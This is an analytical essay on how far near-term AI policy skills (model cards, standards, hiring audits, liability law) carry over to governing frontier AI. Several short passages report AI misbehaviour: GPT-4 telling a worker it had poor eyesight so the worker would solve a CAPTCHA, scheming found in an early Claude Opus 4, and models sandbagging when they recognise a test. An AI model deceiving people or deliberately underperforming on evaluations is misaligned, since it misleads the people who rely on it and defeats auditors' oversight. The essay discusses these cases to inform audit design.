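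An adviser moving into long-term AI governance should therefore expect to do better than a clever beginner but worse than a specialist until they have learned the subject. The time this takes probably matters more than how good they are at the start, but none of these experiments measured it.

### When is an adviser's instinct worth trusting?

In a crisis, officials may have to rely on an adviser's intuition because there's no time for anything else. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for present signs to predict what comes next, and the expert has had long practice with feedback prompt and clear enough to learn those signs. Firefighters and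 nurses meet both conditions in much of their work, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

Someone who negotiates technical standards meets the conditions for developing reliable intuition about part of the job. Many of the same delegates attend meeting after meeting, and they soon object to wording they dislike. After ten years, the negotiator's feeling that delegates will reject a sentence deserves some weight. It is much harder to learn from experience whether the finished standard prevents accidents. Finding out can take years, and by then other things will have changed and the negotiator may have moved to another committee.

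An adviser on transformative AI is in a worse position to learn from experience on the biggest questions. If one country's AI starts improving itself, nobody will have seen governments respond to that before, and there may be no second case to learn from. An adviser can read about how governments dealt with nuclear weapons in 1946, but that gives no feedback on the adviser's own predictions.

Some of the adviser's work is much like the negotiator's, because ministers still misread long memos and agencies still defend their budgets. Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks and not others, and they thought it was common. But professionals often can't tell where their skill stops. A negotiator who is right about the committee every week may come to feel just as sure about how a treaty would change the balance of power.

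Advisers can get better feedback on at least one important matter, their predictions of what new AI models will be able to do. Companies release new frontier models every few months, so anyone who writes down a prediction about the next one can soon check it. Near-term jobs that involve testing models provide this practice, unlike most other near-term jobs.

### Knowing why a method works

Work on adaptive expertise gives more reason to hope that skill can carry over. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the idea in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). A routine expert is fast and accurate on familiar problems, while an adaptive expert also understands why the method works and can change it when the problem changes. Hatano had studied abacus masters, who could do long sums in their heads by picturing the beads. They could remember very long strings of digits, but their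 memory for letters was ordinary.

Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when their work varies, when they can try things and fail without serious consequences, and when those around them value understanding over speed. Near-term AI policy jobs differ widely in these conditions, so two people with five years in the field could be very differently prepared for a new domain. A compliance officer who fills in the same bias-audit template for 40 clients a year has little reason to wonder why the template includes those questions. Someone who has to adapt one rule to a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's lending model will learn which parts of the rule are essential to its purpose.

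An experiment that Charles Judd first ran in 1908 supports the idea that understanding helps. In a 1941 version, which Ballantyne describes, boys at a school in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so a boy who aimed at where the target seemed to be would miss. The experimenters explained refraction to half the boys and then changed the depth of the water. The boys who heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit the target at its new depth.

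This was near transfer, since the gun and water were the same and the occasion was much the same. Ballantyne adds that if the boys had known the next target would be in a liquid with different properties, they would have had no reason to expect their skill to carry over. Similarly, there is reason to expect a policy lesson to carry over only if what it depends on stays the same. An auditor who learns that audit firms go easy on the clients who pay them has learned something about people, which should still hold when the client makes frontier models. A rule of thumb about how long it takes to test a product depends partly on the product, and may be useless for the next one.

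Skill in one field can also help in another without being applied to the new subject. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this indirect use of the ability to do a field's work "referred expertise". A summary of their scheme, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), gives the example of a physicist running a telescope project. Collins and Gary Sanders, a physicist and manager, developed the idea in *They Give You the Keys and Say "Drive It!"* (2007). Sanders had trained in particle physics, managed the construction of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, and then moved to the Thirty Meter Telescope. Particle physics doesn't teach anyone to build a telescope mirror, but a person who has done difficult technical work knows from experience how specialists argue and how a confident estimate goes wrong, and can use this to judge how far to rely on specialists in another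 field.

Managers in this position still have to learn to talk to the new specialists. Collins and Evans call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. They thought it was important for tasks such as peer review. *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World, disagreed, arguing that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could talk like an insider. The physicist would have experience of doing physics, and would have mathematics, instruments and data handling in common with the paper's authors.

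The evidence for referred expertise is thin. Collins and Sanders relied heavily on the experience of Sanders himself, a manager whose career had gone well. Cases of people who ran one large project well and then ruined the next would be more informative. Big physics projects also resemble each other as organizations, which may make skill easier to carry between them. If the idea is right, though, referred expertise comes from having done the work of some field, so for newcomers to AI policy, five years of drafting rules or testing systems should carry over better than five years of commenting on that work.

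### Are advisers who change fields trespassing?

Ballantyne is much less hopeful. He defines epistemic trespassers as experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack either the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

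Pauling clearly left his own field, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing happens on "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Many big questions in AI governance are like this. Whether a government should halt a laboratory's training run depends on what the model might do, what the law allows and how rival countries would react. A specialist in any one of these can easily forget how much of the answer depends on the others.

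Ballantyne considers three excuses that trespassers, experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field, might give: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from their own field settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He expects the last to be among the most common, and the case for near-term work relies on it. He thinks trespassers can seldom justify it, because they have no track record in the new field and small changes of context can stop a skill from transferring. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz without having studied it, it is sensible to ask for a demonstration.

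Thinking skills also depend on knowledge of the subject. A person who knows little about a field can't follow good advice like "consider other explanations," because they can't think of the explanations. Even if the skills carry over, the trespasser still lacks the new field's evidence. Ballantyne expects many trespassers not to notice these gaps, because recognizing a good judgment takes much the same knowledge as making one.

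In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith replies by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a good question for AI, where a researcher may regard a lawyer's opinion on frontier models as trespassing, and the lawyer may think the same of the researcher's draft treaty. Ballantyne's demand for demonstrated skill is fair, but it disqualifies everyone on transformative AI because nobody has a track record there.

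Other critics have replied that fields overlap, so experts can speak with some authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that it shares knowledge with their own. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* similarly thought their training let them discuss neighbouring fields with much more expertise than a layperson, though less than a specialist. The idea that expertise partly carries over fits the experiments better than a sharp boundary between fields does, since the historians who didn't study America did worse than the Americanists but better than the students.

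Ballantyne's position is also milder than the word "trespassing" suggests. He objects to experts holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions, and he suspects that answering most important questions requires some trespassing. His remedy is for the expert to work with a colleague from the other field, who can test the answer and say whether it sounds right. He calls this an easement, after the legal right to cross someone else's land. He concedes in footnotes that a newcomer may not know whether the colleague is representative, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople face a similar difficulty when choosing between experts.

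For an adviser on AI, the easement seems more useful than the warning. Someone must advise the minister, and an adviser who won't go beyond their own field leaves the minister to combine the lawyer's answer with the researcher's. A former standards negotiator can combine them reasonably well with an AI researcher nearby who is willing to point out what wouldn't work.

### Who forecasts AI well?

Most of this research compares how people reason, but forecasts are easier to score because events show who was right. The largest study of political experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. As a group, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

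Tetlock also compared experts forecasting in their own specialty with experts forecasting outside it, and found hardly any difference. Both did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Experts lost little accuracy by leaving their specialty because they had so little advantage within it. How they thought made more difference. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds beat those who explained everything with one big theory, who did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

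The evidence from AI forecasts is more mixed. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events six years later and found it hard to call the overall record anything but "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both could be true, because a forecaster can be right on average across many milestones and still miss the most important development.

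In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds within 45 years. They asked other respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast reached even odds only at 122 years. The two questions are so similar that the gap must come largely from the wording. An official who asks one AI researcher for a date on a long-range question should therefore not put much faith in the reply.

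In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 people took part over four months. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%, but an AI did so that summer. The two groups had disagreed strongly about the risk of human extinction, and their similar short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer either group's view.

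Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined survey forecasts of that year's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

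Individual forecasters were often far too confident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% certain would contain the right answers to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from each other that at most half could contain the right answer.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

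Being close to the subject seems to have helped forecasters in AI, unlike in Tetlock's political questions. But 18 months of fast progress is closer to one test than to hundreds, because anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on almost every question. Company leaders also had commercial reasons to be optimistic, and the same optimism would have made their forecasts wrong in a slow year.

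Neither Tetlock's study nor Todd's compares AI policy specialists with technical ones. The closest comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and in which computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy professionals answer the same questions. Its early results showed no systematic differences between these groups. The results compare the groups' expectations, not their accuracy, but they suggest that policy specialists who follow AI closely don't have unusual expectations about where it is going. They could have formed those expectations by reading the computer scientists' work, which would be good enough for an adviser.

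## Have transparency rules, standards and audits carried over to frontier AI?

An adviser needs a realistic idea of where AI is going and has to know what governments can do about it. Governments now want disclosure, technical standards and audits for frontier AI. People first worked out how to apply these to AI when the systems were far less capable, so we can check how much of the early work survived and whether the same people were still doing it.

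### From model cards to disclosure laws

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to explain what the model is for and how well it works. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), so that people choosing a model could compare fairness as well as accuracy. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections. They cover the model itself, its intended use, its training data, its test data, how well it performs, by which measures and across which "factors", ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users.

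"Factors" are the groups and conditions that might change the results. One example from Mitchell and colleagues was software that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They reported its errors separately for men and women and for younger and older people, because software that works badly for one group can still have a low error rate overall. They meant the whole card to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

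Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out the model's limitations and how they had evaluated it, the information a cautious buyer would most want.

OpenAI adapted the format for its most capable models and called the result a system card, because it also covers the filters and usage rules around a model. The 2023 system card for GPT-4 still described risks, limitations and test results, but many of the tests were new. Outside experts tried to get the model to help with dangerous chemistry. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In one exercise, the model told a human worker that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a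 puzzle designed to keep out machines.

OpenAI also dropped the original format's section on training data and disclosed almost nothing about what GPT-4 was trained on, citing competition and safety. Later system cards were much longer. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages and included a finding by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo had found so much scheming in an early version of the model that it advised Anthropic not to release that version.

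Most of the people who wrote the early system cards had not helped invent model cards. Brundage had joined OpenAI by 2022, when he and four colleagues wrote the company's card for the image generator DALL·E 2. None of them had worked on the 2018 paper that introduced model cards. Google had fired Mitchell in 2021, soon after pushing out her co-author Timnit Gebru in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Any company could use the model card format for free, and frontier developers did so without hiring the people who invented it.

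Legislators then made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card or model card, both of which the statute names. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

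The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form that is closer to the original model card, with questions about where the training data came from and how the developer looked for bias. A separate chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so the main reader is a regulator, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted anyone choosing a model to be able to read the card.

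In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while SB 53 and a similar New York law fully cover only information security. The two state laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the EU code covers in part. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to report errors separately for different groups of people. So California kept the practice of publishing a document at release, but not the comparison between groups that had been the document's main purpose.

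Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model-card paper, did help with the new rules by co-writing a 2025 report for California's governor that shaped SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, who had spent years measuring how much AI companies disclose, was also a co-author. Raji is about the clearest example of someone moving from near-term transparency work to frontier policy, though the report had more than 20 authors and it's unclear who contributed what.

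### Do seats on standards committees pay off later?

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that companies and researchers worried about advanced AI should join international standards bodies while the stakes were still low. The committees were mostly working on trade and present-day ethical concerns, but people who took part would learn how the process worked and gain influence over later standards. Those standards could help rival companies and countries trust each other.

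Two general AI standards followed in 2023. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure and manage. In December, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, records and regular reviews. An outside firm can certify that an organization meets the requirements.

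Neither standard depends much on what kind of AI a company makes, so both apply to frontier developers with little change. In January 2025 the assessment firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate is evidence that a company manages risk in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the standard contains no test for that. A bank with a loan-scoring model and a company with a model that finds software flaws could both earn the same one.

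The tests and thresholds therefore had to be new. In 2024 NIST published a supplement on generative AI covering 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had already adapted the NIST framework to general-purpose models. Anthony Barrett, the lead author, had earlier co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with Seth Baum, whose article on "presentists" and "futurists" described the divide between the two fields. Barrett moved from research on catastrophes to work on standards, the reverse of the route newcomers usually hear about.

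Elham Tabassi took the usual route from standards work to frontier AI. Tabassi had worked at NIST on measuring the quality of fingerprint images, then led the development of its AI framework, and in 2024 became chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that tested frontier models before release. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on how to make advanced AI do what people intend, led the institute's work on AI safety. Tabassi presumably knew far more than Christiano about getting a measurement standard through a government agency, but less about how a model might deceive its testers. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

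Tabassi's career supports part of Cihon's argument, since experience with a general AI standard led to a senior job on frontier AI. But influence over the NIST framework is different from influence over international committees, which have so far had little to do with frontier testing. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act, and the bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead had independent experts draft the code of practice, which took less than a year. Experience on a standards committee would have given someone no special claim to be one of those experts.

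The first standard for evaluating frontier models, AEF-1, also came from a new group, the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the results, and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. These rules are familiar in financial auditing, so the forum's members could borrow them without a seat at an international standards body.

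Cihon's argument could still prove right. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If a standards committee eventually agrees on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the people who wrote that standard will influence what every large developer has to explain. For now, AI models improve faster than committees usually finish documents, so someone who wants to influence frontier standards may do better to join an evaluation group than a committee.

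### From algorithmic audits to frontier audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Mitchell, Gebru and six colleagues, describes how a company can audit its own AI before release. An audit team first decides what to examine, then finds out who built the system and who it affects. It collects documents such as model cards, tests the system, and finally weighs the risks and recommends changes. Much of this process comes from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Five of the nine researchers had also co-written the model-card paper.

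Brundage and colleagues build on earlier work on algorithmic auditing, including frameworks for internal audits, but define a frontier audit much more strictly. Outside auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" must check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues consider a company's own audit team too dependent on the company to give credible assurance, even if the team is separate from the people who build the products.

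They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model that never reaches the public can still do harm if someone steals it or if staff use it carelessly, and an auditor who tests only the public version would miss that risk. Audits should also continue as models change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A hiring algorithm can change after an audit too, but a yearly check makes more sense for software that its maker seldom updates.

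Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. The lowest level matches the best existing practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Companies decided whether to take part, and testing usually happened once.

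Brundage's 2017 career guide recommended short-term policy work as a step towards more pressing questions. Brundage spent much of the following years on policy research at OpenAI, not on auditing hiring software, and then founded AVERI, an institute that works on frontier auditing. That path is closer to the advice to get near the companies than to the advice to start with present-day harms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, whose backgrounds give a rough idea of who else is doing the rebuilding. None of them wrote the 2018 paper on model cards or the 2020 paper on internal audits. Many work for organizations that concentrate on advanced AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and GovAI. But Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, and Ryan Tovcimak works for UL Solutions, a company with a long history of product testing. Charlotte Stix, who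 with Maas had urged near-term and long-term groups to cooperate, coordinated the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI and now works at Apollo Research.

Frontier auditing drew on near-term ideas more often than on near-term auditors. An author list is weak evidence about a profession, because people tend to invite colleagues they already know, but this one fits Roytburg and Miller's co-author data, in which a few people account for most of the links between AI ethics and AI safety.

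### What would a hiring auditor know?

Suppose an auditor has spent five years checking software that scores job applications. New York City has required yearly bias audits of such software since 2023. In a typical audit, the auditor might find that the software recommends 40% of men and 28% of women, so the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the auditor reports a problem.

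A frontier AI company now asks the same auditor to find out whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it deceives the people testing it. Some of the auditor's knowledge would help with each job:

| What the auditor knows | Dangerous capabilities | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| How to compare results for men and women, or for ethnic groups | No | No |
| Employment law and its thresholds | No | No |
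| How many results a test needs | Yes | Partly |
| How to tell whether a test measures the right thing | Partly | Partly |
| How to check that the tested version is the one in use | Yes | Yes |
| How clients narrow an audit or dispute its findings | Yes | Yes |
| How to keep records so that someone else can repeat the audit | Yes | Yes |

The statistics help because small tests can mislead in cybersecurity as easily as in hiring. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the auditor runs 20 independent attempts, there is about an 82% chance that all of them will fail (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). An attacker who can make 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A good hiring auditor would see that 20 failures are weak evidence that the model can't break in.

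But the auditor also has to know what counts as a fair attempt to draw out a model's abilities. A hiring audit measures how software treats ordinary applicants, while a test for dangerous capabilities has to find the most that a model can do with a skilled and determined user. Testers call this elicitation, and it can involve rewriting instructions, giving the model better tools or training it further on the task. Someone who has never attacked a computer network may run 500 attempts with poor instructions and conclude that the model is harmless. An auditor's experience in judging whether a test measures the right thing therefore helps only partly, because judging a hacking test also requires knowledge of hacking.

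Deceptive models are even harder to audit. Hiring software gives an application the same score whether or not an auditor is watching, but a frontier model might recognize a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does so every time, running more tests won't help, because the results will all be wrong in the same way. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or internal workings, and would have learned nothing about how to interpret either from five years of hiring audits.

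The more general skills are still valuable. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to confirm that the model they test is the one customers use, and to document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat them. They also warn that a company can technically keep a promise while narrowing the audit until it misses the main risks. Someone who has audited hiring tools probably has experience with clients trying this that an excellent hacker straight out of university lacks.

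It therefore makes sense for the hiring auditor to work on a team. Brundage and colleagues expect few organizations to have all the necessary skills in the near future, so they suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for the skills it lacks. The hiring auditor could examine the company's records and decision-making while specialists test the model. Putting the hiring auditor in charge would be riskier, because the lead auditor has to judge whether the specialists' tests were good enough.

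### The White House accord

Such audits moved closer to normal practice on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack or otherwise get into technical systems in unintended ways;
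2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law eventually (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump described the accord as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

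The companies set dates in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

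The four commitments would look familiar to anyone who has worked in corporate auditing, where companies have internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. But the subject matter is new, especially models that break into computer systems by themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because its signatories did not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire experienced testers and give them wide access, while another hired a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, and both could claim to have kept their commitments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and certified Anthropic in 2025, so stricter rules about qualifications could benefit its business. The criticism is still correct.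 The similar voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023 didn't specify who would do the auditing either, as the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted.

New York City's rules for hiring software do define independence. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either during the audit. Someone who had worked on those rules could have drafted a similar clause for the accord fairly quickly. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, points out in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that AI companies remain free to decide the scope of their own oversight. New York's experience is a reason to take that criticism seriously, because employers there largely decided for themselves whether the law covered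 their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders had no way to tell.

The city's definition wouldn't be enough for frontier AI, though. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under supervision. New York's rules don't address qualifications, and Desai thinks neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, nor professional auditors, who know how to examine controls and evidence, are automatically qualified.

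## Does knowledge of liability and procurement carry over?

Frontier audits needed new tests, but courts can apply existing accident law to a new machine without new rules. Government buyers can also add new conditions to a familiar type of contract. Lawyers who learned about liability or procurement by working on ordinary AI products therefore have some reason to expect their knowledge to remain useful.

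### Who pays when a driverless car kills someone?

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

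Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, so no court decided the claim. In court, the family could have argued that Uber was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If keeping the emergency braking on would have cost Uber $1 million in delays and prevented $10 million in expected harm, turning it off was negligent by that test.

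Under strict liability, the family wouldn't have had to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products too. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been reasonable, which is close to asking about negligence.

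Either way, the claimant has to prove causation, which roughly means that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness or defect and was a foreseeable result of it. Several parties can share the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system and had reached down for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

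If a frontier model helped someone release a pathogen, a specialist in driverless-car liability would know to ask whether the developer took reasonable care before release, whether it could have foreseen this use, and whether the criminal's own decision relieves it of responsibility. But the evidence would probably be much worse. A driverless car records what it did in the seconds before a crash, while investigators might never learn which of an attacker's textbooks, helpers and AI models made the attack possible.

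### When the harm is larger than the company

Even perfect evidence would not help if the company couldn't pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion (0.01 × $100 billion), but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payout is only $200 million (0.01 × $20 billion). Spending $500 million on safety would remove the risk and leave society $500 million better off. But the company would be $300 million worse off, so it would refuse if it cared only about money.

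Replacing negligence with strict liability makes no difference here. Refusing to spend $500 million to prevent $1 billion in expected harm is negligent, so under either rule the company would be liable and could pay at most $20 billion. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

The company also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the damages would still exceed its assets and insurance. A $10 million precaution that halved the harm to $50 billion would save society $500 million in expectation but save the company nothing. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people.

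Lawyers who work on driverless cars seldom see a liable company that can't pay, because a large carmaker can cover the damages from almost any single crash. If they assumed the same in long-term AI governance, they would badly overestimate how much liability deters. Someone who had worked on asbestos would be less likely to make this mistake, since injury claims drove the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982.

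### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. His main proposal is for courts to make companies pay for possible catastrophes in advance, by awarding punitive damages when those companies cause smaller harms.

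In the example, the company doesn't have to pay for $800 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in its safety measures also creates a 10% chance of a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for. If a court would add $8 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company's expected payout would rise by $800 million (0.1 × $8 billion), to $1 billion. A $500 million precaution that removed both risks would then be worth buying.

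The scheme depends on small accidents being more likely than catastrophes. If the smaller accident also had only a 1% chance, the court would have to award $80 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that his scheme would do little about dangers that rarely produce near misses.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, it could train a model to refuse amateurs' clumsy requests while a skilled attacker could still get help. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He proposes making damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable one.

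An American tort lawyer would also see at once that a very large punitive award might be unconstitutional. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $50 million of harm, an $8 billion award would be 160 times the compensation. A statute might help, since courts also consider the penalties that legislatures have approved for similar conduct, but it couldn't override the Constitution.

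Someone also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If a court put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the correct award would fall from $8 billion to $800 million. A liability lawyer can explain how the estimate is used but has no special ability to make it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks technical researchers to lay the groundwork for this calculation.

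Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, an outline of one of his talks, says developers would need more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the company would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk and pay the claim.

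The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required the operators of large reactors to carry insurance but has capped their liability. Operators now also share the cost of an accident at any one plant, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. That is less than a fifth of the harm in the example, and liability still gives operators no incentive to prevent harm beyond the cap.

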